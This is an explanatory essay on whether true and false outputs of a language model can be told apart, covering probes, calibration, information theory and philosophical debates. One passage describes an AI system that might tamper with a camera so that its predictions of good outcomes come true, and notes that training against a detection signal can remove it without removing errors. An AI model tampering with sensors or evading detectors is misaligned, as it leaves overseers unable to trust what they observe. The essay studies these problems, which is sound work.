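# Telling good outputs from bad when one process produces both

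## The argument from a shared process, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such a model. A few months after its release, two researchers, Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane, tried it as an aid to scientific writing. Some of the text it wrote on biological subjects was accurate. But when they asked for evidence, it gave five references to papers from the early 2000s that did not exist, with database numbers that belonged to unrelated work. The same network produced the accurate text and the invented references by the same kind of calculation. People in the field use the term "hallucination" for an output that is plausible but factually false.

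Pairs like this one invite a short argument:

- **Premise:** one process produces both the good outputs and the bad ones.
- **Conclusion:** therefore nobody can tell the good outputs from the bad ones.

The argument also appears in discussions of deception and of misgeneralization (competent behaviour in new situations that follows a rule or goal the designers did not intend), but false statements are the simplest case.

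Both halves of the argument are vague. Here, a "shared process" means one mechanism that produces both the good and the bad outputs, such as a single neural network predicting the next token. "Separation" means sorting good outputs from bad better than chance, using evidence available to a stated observer. The choice of observer matters a lot. Someone reading ChatGPT's five references has only the words to go on. An engineer who runs the model can also inspect the numbers inside it. A librarian can search for the papers and find within minutes that they are missing. Proponents of the argument can't mean that the librarian will fail, so the conclusion is substantive only if it is that no observer can separate the outputs without checking them against the world.

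The claim that an observer "cannot tell apart" good and bad outputs could mean that the observer cannot beat chance, or that the observer cannot sort them well enough to rely on the result. A single method that beats chance on new cases refutes the first version but may not refute the second. How much error is tolerable depends on the kind of output, since a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a bad film recommendation.

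### How a language model produces an answer

The program first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal states, also called activations or hidden states. From the last vector the network computes a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

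*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the answer.

Suppose that a small, weak model is asked for the capital of Australia, that each city name is a single token, and that at temperature *T* = 1 the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Over many runs, about four in ten answers will be false. Lowering *T* to 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so false answers become rarer. Raising *T* to 2 takes their square roots and rescales them, which lowers Canberra to about 0.47. At every temperature, the program uses the same routine for true and false answers, in which the network computes the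 probabilities and a random draw picks the city.

This is a nearly pure case of a shared process, yet the two answers leave different traces. The model assigned Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.3. Once the program adds a city to the text, the network processes that city too, so the internal states of the two runs differ from then on. This doesn't show that the differences depend on which answer is true. On another question, the same model might assign the false answer a probability of 0.9.

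The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over a vast body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. This procedure does not label any sentence as true or false, but true continuations are likelier to the extent that people write true things more often than chance would predict. Present-day chatbots are also trained in later stages to give answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly, but they still produce those answers one token at a time.

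### Probes, scores and what they measure

An engineer who suspects that the internal states carry information about correctness can test the suspicion with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from those states. They put a few thousand questions with known answers to the model. For each answer they record the vector **h** at a chosen layer and token, and they note whether the answer was right. Then they fit a formula such as

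*s* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

in which **w** is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Last, they apply the formula to questions that played no part in the fitting. Skipping that step would be fatal, because a formula with thousands of adjustable weights can simply memorise its examples. A probe that does well on the new questions shows that an observer with access to the internal states can read off something about correctness. It does not show that the model itself makes any use of that information.

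The usual measure of how well a score separates good outputs from bad is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen good output has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false answers score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The exception is the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1.0, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 is also useful, because the observer can reverse the ranking.

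When errors are rare, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers are false, a threshold that flags 80% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones will flag 40 false answers and 190 true ones, so about five in six warnings will be false alarms. The detector meets the definition of separation above and does far better than chance, but a user who had to follow up every warning might well stop using it.

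Discussions of whether a model "knows when it is wrong" often confuse calibration with discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level it uses, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates correct answers from errors, which the AUROC measures.

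A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but every correct answer ties with every false one, so the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence figures therefore can't help anyone decide which answers to discard.

A second model could have the same accuracy but report 90% confidence in half its answers and 30% in the other half, with both figures accurate. It would also be calibrated and get 600 answers right in a thousand. But 450 of the 600 correct answers would have the high figure, against only 50 of the 400 false ones, giving an AUROC of 0.81. A badly calibrated model can also separate correct answers from errors. If a model with 60% accuracy attached 99% confidence to each correct answer and 98% to each error, its figures would sort the answers perfectly,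 although they would be far too high. Evidence that a model is well or badly calibrated therefore doesn't establish whether anyone can pick out its errors.

### Who holds the premise, and who holds the conclusion

The premise is much older than language models. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach published *Knowledge and Error* in 1905, and Gori and Guzzardi, in *Ernst Mach*, call it his main philosophical work. Mach wrote there that knowledge and error "flow from the same mental sources" and that "only success can tell one from the other". This is the English wording that circulates among safety researchers, and a reader, mamund (2014), copied it from one of their books.

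Some of Mach's illustrations come from animals. A frog feeds by snapping at insects, and the same habit, working normally, gets it caught when it snaps at a moving scrap of cloth on a hook. Mach had found a similar pattern in eyesight forty years earlier. When a disc with black and white sectors spins, an observer sees bands that one would not expect from a plain gradation of grey. Gori and Guzzardi relate that scientists usually attributed such effects to errors of judgement. Mach attributed them to the normal working of the retina, where the response at each point depends on its surroundings.

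Mach holds a strong form of the premise but still allows a test, since the frog that swallows the cloth discovers its mistake. The word "only" in Mach's sentence appears to rule out discovering it sooner. Mach probably did not mean this so strictly, though the literal reading would be the more interesting conclusion. Mach described science as a continuing adaptation of thoughts to facts, and an animal that adapts can learn from earlier hooks to be wary of a new piece of cloth. A probe works in much the same way. Its makers need to know which earlier answers were right in order to train it, but the finished probe can score a new answer before anyone has checked it.

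Vladimir Lenin, who attacked Mach's philosophy at book length in 1908, did not dispute the test either. In *The Criterion of Practice in the Theory of Knowledge*, he quotes Mach's remark about success and complains that Mach does not explain why success should count. Lenin argues that knowledge can be useful to a living creature only when it reflects a truth that does not depend on that creature, so success in practice shows that ideas correspond to things. He also admits that practice can never completely confirm or refute any idea. Lenin and Mach disagree about what success proves, but both assume that it separates knowledge from error at least some of the time.

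A century later Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, applied Mach's remark about minds to organisations. In *The ETTO Principle*, which is about accidents at work, Hollnagel says that people constantly adjust what they do to the conditions they meet, and usually give up some thoroughness to gain efficiency (the initials stand for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off"). Mostly this works. When it ends badly, the outcome is due to "the very same processes that produce successes", not to a special malfunction. The passage that mamund copied out comes from this book, and it ends with Hollnagel's paraphrase of Mach, that success and failure have the same origins and "only the outcome can distinguish one from the other". That sentence comes nearer to the full conclusion than any other in this literature.

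Hollnagel's other writings make it hard to read the sentence literally. The fullest statement of his view is in a white paper on hospitals, *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, in which Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) contrast two ways of thinking about safety. In "Safety-I", their name for the conventional view, work has two distinct modes, functioning and malfunctioning, and safety consists in finding and fixing the malfunctions. "Safety-II", which they recommend, treats everyday variation in how people work as the source of both good and bad outcomes. They point out that a procedure that fails once in 10,000 times goes right the other 9,999 times, and that an investigator who studies only the failure does not know how the successes came about. They call it a safe bet that something that goes wrong has gone right many times before.

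But they limit the claim. They grant that some adverse outcomes do come from failures and malfunctions, and they think the assumption of two modes is valid for technological components. In *Resilience Engineering*, a web page about his field, Hollnagel writes that things go wrong "in (more or less) the same way" as they go right, and the words in brackets weaken the claim a good deal. (In an interview with the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, he said "basically the same way".) On the same web page, he asks organisations to monitor their own work so that they can catch a developing situation before it becomes serious, and to look for leading indicators, which are signs that correlate with later events. Such signs could not exist if the outcome alone distinguished failure from success. Hollnagel's practical advice is that investigators should study how ordinary work goes, because accidents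 come from it too.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with forty years in safety engineering, rejected almost all of this. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man that resembles little or nothing safety engineers have done in at least seventy years. She had never met an engineer who believed that designers can foresee everything, and engineers commonly call what designers miss "unknown unknowns". She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly where it draws resources away from methods that work, and objects that it focuses almost entirely on human operators. In her view, engineers must build flexibility and resilience into the system as a whole. She also finds it puzzling that Hollnagel spends some 200 pages criticizing current practice and then recommends continuing it, alongside the study of what goes right.

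Leveson's complaint is mainly about Hollnagel's picture of her profession and about which methods save lives. She largely leaves aside the common origin of success and failure, but her complaint still bears on the conclusion. She defends a tradition, called System Safety by its practitioners, that exists to deal with hazards before an accident. If it has been as successful in aerospace and defence as she claims, then people have long been acting on something other than the outcome. Hollnagel would presumably agree, given his leading indicators.

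Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI at Tesla and was then working at OpenAI, gave the premise its best-known form for large language models (LLMs). In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced that December, Karpathy wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do". He called the models dream machines. In his account, the prompt starts a dream, the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training documents, and the result is usually useful. People call the result a hallucination, and treat it as a defect, only when it is false, but in Karpathy's view the model is then "doing what it always does".

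That part of the post is widely repeated as a slogan. In it Karpathy asserts the premise about as strongly as anyone has, but he rejects the conclusion in the rest of the post, which The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* summarises. He distinguished the bare model from an assistant, a larger system with a language model inside it, and accepted that hallucination is a real problem for assistants. He then listed ways to reduce it. Some use outside information, such as retrieved documents or software tools. Others use only the model itself: a developer can draw several answers to the same question and look for inconsistencies among them, or can decode the model's uncertainty from its activations. Anyone who proposes decoding uncertainty this way is assuming that the model's good and bad outputs differ internally in some usable way.

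Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024, *Ethics and Information Technology*) give the most careful version of the premise. They argue that a chatbot's false statements should be called "bullshit" rather than "hallucination", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with no concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they argue, it has no intention to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to produce text that passes for human writing, not to convey truths. They conclude that it is indifferent to truth either way, and call its output "soft" bullshit. They reserve "hard" bullshit for cases with an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and are less sure that ChatGPT qualifies.

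One of their objections to "hallucination" is that it suggests a lapse. Some philosophers of perception, the disjunctivists, hold that a hallucination is a different kind of mental event from seeing, even when the person having it cannot tell. Hicks and colleagues deny that a chatbot's errors are like that. A false output, they write, is not "an unusual or deviant form" of what the model usually does, and "the very same process occurs when its outputs happen to be true". (Disjunctivism, incidentally, pairs two different processes with an observer who cannot tell their results apart, which already suggests that the origin of an output and the possibility of recognising it are separate matters.)

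They advise that "we should be wary of relying upon any of these outputs", and say that the inaccuracies show the program to be bullshitting even when it is right. This advice is for people who have only the text in front of them, and it rests on a claim about what the program is for. The three authors allow that a chatbot may be more accurate than chance, because true sentences are more likely continuations and good bullshit usually contains some truth. They do not argue that an observer with better evidence would fail to sort its true statements from its false ones. A popular version of the case, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, is even more plainly about which word to use. Its reasons against "hallucinating" include the risk that the word leads people to treat a chatbot as a person, and the risk that blame shifts from programmers and users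 to the program.

None of these authors draws the full conclusion. Mach and Hollnagel make a claim about causes and still use the outcome as a test. Karpathy proposes his own tests, and the Glasgow philosophers argue about vocabulary and trust. The full argument adds a step to their premise. In its most defensible form, it says that an observer who has the model's output, and perhaps its internal states, but has not yet checked the answer against the world can do no better than chance at telling good outputs from bad.

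## What a shared process does and does not imply

The full argument is invalid because an observer can sometimes tell good outputs from bad even when one process produces both. Suppose a spring scale measures up to 5 kg, at which point a stop keeps the spring from stretching further. The scale correctly reads 3 kg for a 3 kg bag of flour but incorrectly reads 5 kg for a 7 kg bag. The same spring produces both readings, yet anyone who knows how the scale works can trust a reading below 5 kg and distrust a reading of exactly 5 kg.

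To see why in general, write *f* for the process. Its output, and whatever traces it leaves, depend on the input *x* and, where chance plays a part, on a random draw *r*:

(output, traces) = *f*(*x*, *r*)

Good and bad outputs produced by the same process *f* can still come from different inputs or different draws. Sharing a process does not determine whether those differences affect anything an observer can see. Let *Z* be the evidence the observer has, *P* the distribution of *Z* across good outputs, and *Q* its distribution across bad ones. Some rule for telling good outputs from bad using *Z* beats chance if and only if *P* and *Q* differ.

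The premise has some value as evidence. Errors caused by a separate fault, such as a cracked gear, often carry marks of that fault. When one process produces both good and bad outputs, we lose that reason to expect a difference between them, but other reasons may remain, as they do with the scale.

### How well the best observer can do

The gap between *P* and *Q* also sets a ceiling on performance. Statisticians measure the gap with the total variation distance, or TV. The definition in *Lecture 2* (2025), notes from a University of Washington computer science course, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same event *A*. When *Z* takes separate values, this equals half the sum of the differences at each value:

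TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

Now suppose that good and bad outputs are equally common. A rule for sorting them amounts to a set *A* of evidence values: the observer calls an output good if *Z* falls in *A* and bad if it doesn't. The observer is then right about a share *P*(*A*) of the good outputs and a share 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the bad ones, so

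accuracy = ½*P*(*A*) + ½(1 − *Q*(*A*)) = ½(1 + *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*))

The best choice of *A* contains every value that is at least as likely among good outputs as among bad ones. With that choice *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) equals TV, and the best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2

Tossing coins to decide doubtful cases can't raise this figure, because a randomised rule only averages the results of fixed ones.

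The lecture notes also prove an equivalent definition of TV that makes the formula easier to understand. If each good output is paired with a bad one so that the evidence matches in as many pairs as possible, TV is the share of pairs in which the evidence still differs. At best, an observer judges both outputs in those pairs correctly. In the remaining pairs, the evidence is the same for both outputs, so any verdict is right about one and wrong about the other. The observer's accuracy is therefore at most TV + ½(1 − TV), which is (1 + TV)/2 again.

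When good outputs outnumber bad ones, plain accuracy can be misleading. A rule that labels every output good is 75% accurate on a model that is right 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of good outputs the rule accepts and the share of bad outputs it rejects. Its maximum is (1 + TV)/2 regardless of the proportion of good outputs, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of good and bad outputs.

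### A thousand answers

A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. Of its 250 errors, 200 are on unfamiliar subjects, which its training data barely covered, and 50 are on familiar ones. An engineer finds a familiarity signal in the model's internal states. The signal is active for 90% of the right answers, 90% of the errors on familiar subjects and 10% of the errors on unfamiliar ones.

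| | Right answers | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fires | 675 | 45 | 20 | 740 |
| Signal does not fire | 75 | 5 | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 750 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the engineer lets the model answer only when the signal fires, users get 675 right answers and 65 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 25% to 8.8%. But the model declines 260 questions, 75 of which it would have answered correctly.

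The signal fires on 90% of right answers and on 65 of the 250 errors, or 26%. Because the signal has only two values, TV is the difference between those shares, 0.64, and the best balanced accuracy and the AUROC are both 0.82. Filtering on this crude signal removes about three quarters of the errors, even though one network produced every answer.

Of the 65 errors that remain, 45 are familiar ones. The signal fires on exactly the same share of familiar errors as of right answers, so TV between those two groups is 0 and the engineer can't use the signal to tell them apart any better than chance. The rule drops five familiar errors only because it drops one in ten of everything that looks familiar, including right answers. Between right answers and unfamiliar errors, by contrast, TV is 0.8.

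The overall result therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors. If the numbers were swapped, so that 200 errors were familiar and 50 unfamiliar, the signal would fire on 185 errors. The error rate among the answers given would fall only to 21.5%, TV would drop to 0.16, and balanced accuracy would be 0.58, even though the process was shared exactly as before. The argument from a shared process would seem hopeless to someone who tested only unfamiliar errors, but might seem proved to someone who tested only familiar ones.

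### What further processing can add

The engineer might hope to rescue the 45 by analysing the signal more cleverly. That can't work, and the reason is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let *Y* record whether an answer is right, *H* the model's internal state, and *S* any reading that someone computes from *H*. If *S* depends on *Y* only by way of *H*, then

*I*(*Y*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *H*)

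Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A reading of an internal state cannot carry more information about correctness than the state itself does.

The same holds for TV, because the observer can compute *S* from *H*, so any rule that uses *S* is also a rule that uses *H*. Careless processing loses information. If faulty software flips the familiarity signal at random one time in four, the signal's TV falls from 0.64 to 0.32 and its best balanced accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.66.

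A probe that works therefore sets a minimum for how much information the internal state contains about correctness. In the example, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is about 0.81 bits, and the familiarity signal removes about 0.27 bits, so the state must contain at least that much. The state may also contain information that a probe fails to find. The familiarity signal misses the 45 familiar errors, but some other feature of the same internal states might identify them.

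The inequality applies only to readings whose sole source is the internal state. A librarian who looks up a reference, or a reader who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, can do better than any probe because they have evidence that never passed through the model.

If the observer may use any rule, the rule could be a memorized list. Each of the 1,000 questions probably leaves a slightly different vector in the network, so an observer with a list of the 750 vectors that went with right answers could sort all 1,000 perfectly, and TV for the full internal state would be 1. But to write the list, somebody would have to check every answer against the world, and the list would be useless for question 1,001. For practical purposes, the formal condition has to be limited to rules that an observer could find and use on new cases.

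Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a restriction of this kind into the definition of information. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst without that computing power learns nothing. So Xu and colleagues first fix a family *V* of predictors that the observer is able to use. They then ask how much the evidence improves the best predictor in that family:

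*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*Z*](*Y*)

*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*)

In these formulas, *f*[*Z*](*Y*) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the true value of *Y* given *Z*, and ∅ means no evidence. The result is ordinary (Shannon) mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor, or just the information a linear probe can use if *V* contains only linear probes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the quantity "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

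Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting the messages does so, and Xu and colleagues describe this as "invalidating the famous data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with the same measure, states more carefully that processing creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, because the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information. A simple probe may therefore do much better on a late layer of a network than on an earlier one, even though the late layer is computed only from the earlier one and so cannot contain more information about correctness.

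### When separation fails

Four conditions can prevent an observer from telling good outputs from bad: the system's internal states are the same in both cases and only the world differs, the observer sees too little of the system, the difference exists but takes too much computation to find, or the observer has no labelled errors to learn from. These conditions need different remedies, and only the first makes the task impossible for every observer who looks only at the system.

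Bertrand Russell's stopped clock shows how right and wrong outputs can come from identical states. In the version that Cambridge Blog takes from Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948), someone glances at a wall clock, believes that it is 9:12, and is right, although the clock had stopped at 9:12 the day before. Russell used a stopped clock in *My Philosophical Development* to argue that a true belief need not be knowledge. It is also an example of failed separation, because the hands and gears are in the same position at 9:12, when the reading is right, as at 3:00, when it is wrong. *P* and *Q* are identical, so TV is 0.

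An inspector who notices that the clock has stopped learns that it is wrong for 1,438 of the 1,440 minutes in a day. The inspector can then call every reading wrong and almost never be mistaken. Balanced accuracy is still 0.5, because this policy also rejects the two correct readings. The inspector needs evidence from outside the clock, such as a watch, to find those two.

A language model can be in this position. Suppose a user asks a model who holds some public office, without mentioning a date, and the program always picks the most likely token. The user asks the same question again the day after the office-holder resigns. Every number inside the network is the same both times, but the answer has gone from true to false. Less extreme cases matter more in practice. Researchers have found that some wrong answers from language models come with internal states that largely overlap with those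 of right answers.

The situation is less hopeless when an observer sees too little, because someone else may see enough. In the thousand-answer example, the engineer works with a TV of 0.64, while a reader who finds every answer equally fluent may have a TV near 0. The remedy for the reader is more access. People arguing about whether "we" can tell good outputs from bad often switch between meaning the engineer and meaning the reader.

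It is harder to say how much computation is needed to tell good outputs from bad. Intercepted messages in a strong code show that evidence can be present yet infeasible to extract, but it is less clear that the workings of a predictor can hide a difference in the same way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for methods of keeping AI systems safe even in the worst case, has studied this problem in systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. Such a system might predict smiling faces on a camera because people will be happy, or because someone will tamper with the camera. These are different mechanisms with the same predicted result, and ARC wants to know whether an efficient procedure can always tell such mechanisms apart.

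The closest example to a hard case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* comes from the Fermat test, a test of whether a number *n* is prime. It takes a smaller number *a* and checks whether dividing *a*ⁿ by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Every prime passes for every *a*, and almost every number that passes is prime. But a few composites, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which by coincidence all divide 560. A prime passes for the simpler reason that its only prime factor is itself. An observer whose only evidence is the Fermat test cannot tell Carmichael numbers from primes.

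Mathematicians have efficient tests that catch Carmichael numbers. ARC worries that a training procedure might find the equivalent of the Fermat test but not of the better ones, as people did for many years. Selection makes this problem worse, because a test that works on random cases can fail on cases chosen because they passed it. A random number that passes the Fermat test is almost certainly prime, but someone who searches for a number that passes and also has a property rare among primes and common among composites may well end up with a Carmichael number.

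ARC hopes to show that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished with a reasonable amount of computation. The post's author knows of no clear counterexample but is only slightly reassured by this, because the claim is so broad and nobody has yet defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. The author guesses there is a 20% chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, even outputs from different processes will sometimes be impossible to tell apart in practice.

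The last obstacle is a lack of labelled errors. Without an answer key, the engineer with the familiarity signal can see that it fires on 740 answers and not on the other 260, but the pattern would look the same if the signal tracked the length of the question. If the engineer checks 20 answers from each group, about 18 with the signal should turn out right, against about 6 without it. Those 40 labels are plenty for testing one candidate signal, but an engineer who has to pick from thousands needs far more, or some candidates will look good by luck.

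The labelled examples also have to resemble the cases the observer will meet later. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that estimates of usable information assume that the data for choosing the predictor and the data for testing it have the same distribution. A probe fitted to errors about geography may be useless for errors about medicine. Theorists have made the requirements for labels and computation precise, though they don't always define an error the same way.

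A signal can also become less reliable when developers train the system against it, because training may remove the difference the signal relied on without removing the errors.

### What counts as the same process

One could object that the spring scale's right and wrong readings may come from different processes, since the stop takes over from the spring at 5 kg. The objection is fair, but it also raises a difficulty for the premise, because whether two outputs come from the "same process" depends on how finely one describes what happened.

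Philosophers know this difficulty from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) ask the reader to imagine Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The sequence of events in Smith's eyes and brain happens only once, and only a repeatable type of process can be reliable or unreliable. But the sequence belongs to endlessly many types. These include forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable; judging from a distinctively maple-like appearance, which is more reliable; and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. A reliabilist has to say which type's reliability determines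 whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for an answer. It must pick types by a principle, not case by case to suit the verdict. Its verdicts must be defensible. And it must describe the process without judging how good the evidence was. They argue that the obvious candidates fail. Everyday types such as "a brief and hasty scan" are too broad, since a glance is enough to establish that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has. Scientific types fail too, because one act of seeing is at once an electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual process. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

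Philosophers draw different conclusions from the generality problem. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats much of it as an empirical question about how often people agree when they judge reliability. M. A. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, so reliabilists have no special reason to be embarrassed by it.

The thousand answers have the same structure. If the process is described as "the network predicts the next token", a single process produces all of them and is right 75% of the time. If the description also specifies whether the familiarity signal fires, one process produces 740 of the answers, with the signal firing, and is right 91% of the time, while another produces the other 260 and is right 29% of the time. These descriptions are all true. A proponent of the argument picks the coarsest one, under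 which the premise holds, and then draws a conclusion that requires the process to be uniform at every finer level too.

The opposite mistake is to distinguish processes only by whether their answers are true. A critic could try to refute the premise by saying that true answers come from a "knowing" process and false ones from a "guessing" process. If the only way to tell which process was at work is to check the answer, the critic has just renamed truth and falsity. Conee and Feldman's third requirement rules out something close to this. The familiarity signal meets that requirement because the engineer can describe it as a pattern of numbers without mentioning whether any answer is right.

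An observer can sort outputs without solving the generality problem. Reliabilists have to identify one relevant process type for each belief, because the belief's justification depends on that type's reliability. To sort outputs, an observer needs only an observable type whose reliability differs from the average, and can use several at once if the data allow.

### The reverse inference about perception

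The dispute over disjunctivism in the philosophy of perception is similar, but the inference runs in the opposite direction. "Hallucination" here has its older meaning of seeming to perceive something that is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) uses the term "common kind claim" for the view that seeing an object, suffering an illusion and hallucinating all involve conscious experience of the same nature. Disjunctivists deny this claim, and their opponents accept it.

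J. M. Hinton, the British philosopher generally credited with first stating the view clearly, argued in 1967 and again in 1973 that other philosophers had no good reason to assume that when a person can't tell two experiences apart, this must be because the experiences share a nature. When people say "I seem to see a flash of light", they may mean only that either they see one or they are having the illusion of seeing one, and this doesn't name a further event common to both cases. If someone asks how a person could mistake one experience for the other unless the two had something in common, Hinton's answer is that they may merely seem to have something in common.

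Hinton's opponents infer that two experiences are of the same kind because they are indistinguishable, while proponents of the shared-process argument infer that outputs are indistinguishable because the same process produced them. Neither inference is valid. Hinton's opponents do have a better argument, though. Scott Sturgeon points out that a person who seems to see a rock flying towards them will duck, and that ducking is equally rational whether or not the rock is real. Sturgeon thinks the most obvious explanation is that both cases involve the same kind of mental state. This is an inference to the best explanation, so disjunctivists have to answer it with a rival explanation.

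M. G. F. Martin, another disjunctivist, argues that anyone who concludes that two experiences must share their felt qualities because people can't find a difference by introspection is assuming that introspection would reveal any difference. Martin considers this a substantial assumption about people's powers of self-knowledge and thinks those who rely on it must defend it. An engineer who concludes from one failed probe that right and wrong answers have the same internal states is making the same assumption about the probe.

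John McDowell argues that someone who sees a tree has better grounds for believing in it than someone who hallucinates one. Some philosophers disagree. They reason that because a hallucination can be indistinguishable from seeing, the difference must lie outside the person's own point of view, and that nothing outside it can affect how good the person's grounds are. The Glasgow philosophers' advice to be wary of all of a chatbot's outputs, including the true ones, slightly resembles this position. McDowell rejects the first step, arguing that when a person sees a tree, the fact itself is open to view, and the experience is not the same as a hallucination. Other critics do not dispute the first step but reject the second. They argue that facts a person cannot detect, such as the reliability of their eyesight, can still affect whether a belief is justified.

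Howard Robinson's argument against disjunctivism starts from causes, as the shared-process argument does. Suppose a scientist could produce a perfectly matching hallucination of a tree by activating the same brain processes that occur when a person sees one. On the principle "same proximate cause, same immediate effect", the two experiences must be of the same kind. Disjunctivists usually reject the principle. They hold that the tree is part of the experience of seeing it, as well as one of its causes, so matching brain processes are not enough to make the experiences the same kind. Both sides can still agree that a scan of the relevant brain processes would look the same in either case, and that a bystander could tell the cases apart by looking for the tree.

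## What theorems say about detecting errors

The closest result to a proof that nobody can tell a model's true statements from its false ones comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that a detector that learns only from true statements will usually fail, even with unlimited time, but one that learns from both true and false statements can always succeed. Both results are about a game whose rules matter for what follows.

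### A detector against an adversary

The game begins with a numbered list of possible worlds, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on. The list may be infinite. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. (Learning theorists call such a set a "language" because the field began with the study of grammar.) An adversary secretly picks one world, *K*, as the real one. The adversary also picks a set *G*, which stands for everything a language model can output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains even one statement outside *K*.

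The adversary then reveals the statements in *K* one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every true statement must eventually appear. After each one, the detector may make finitely many queries of the form "can the model output this?" and must then give a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. The detector wins if its verdicts are all correct from some point on, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point.

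Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with whole numbers in place of statements. World *L*ᵢ contains the multiples of *i*. If the real world is the even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, since 3 and 9 are odd.

They also claim, mistakenly, that no detector can win on this list of worlds. The smallest multiple of *i* is *i* itself, so a detector can use the smallest number revealed so far as its guess at *i*. It can then check more and more of the model's outputs for numbers that are not multiples of that guess. Once the adversary reveals *i*, the guess is correct from then on, and the detector will eventually find any hallucination. The mistake does not affect their theorems, but a different list is needed to show how a detector can lose.

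Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those from 1 to *n*, for some *n*, and the model can output every whole number. The adversary reveals the number 1 over and over. This is consistent with 1 being the only true statement, in which case the model hallucinates, so a winning detector must eventually report hallucination. The adversary then switches to 2 and repeats it until the detector again reports hallucination, then moves on to 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every whole number, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector has wrongly reported hallucination infinitely many times. E. Mark Gold introduced this style of argument in 1967.

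### Detection and identification

Gold studied language identification, a task that looks harder because the algorithm has to name the real world *K* itself. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can win on a list of worlds if and only if some algorithm can identify the real world on that list, so the two tasks are equally hard.

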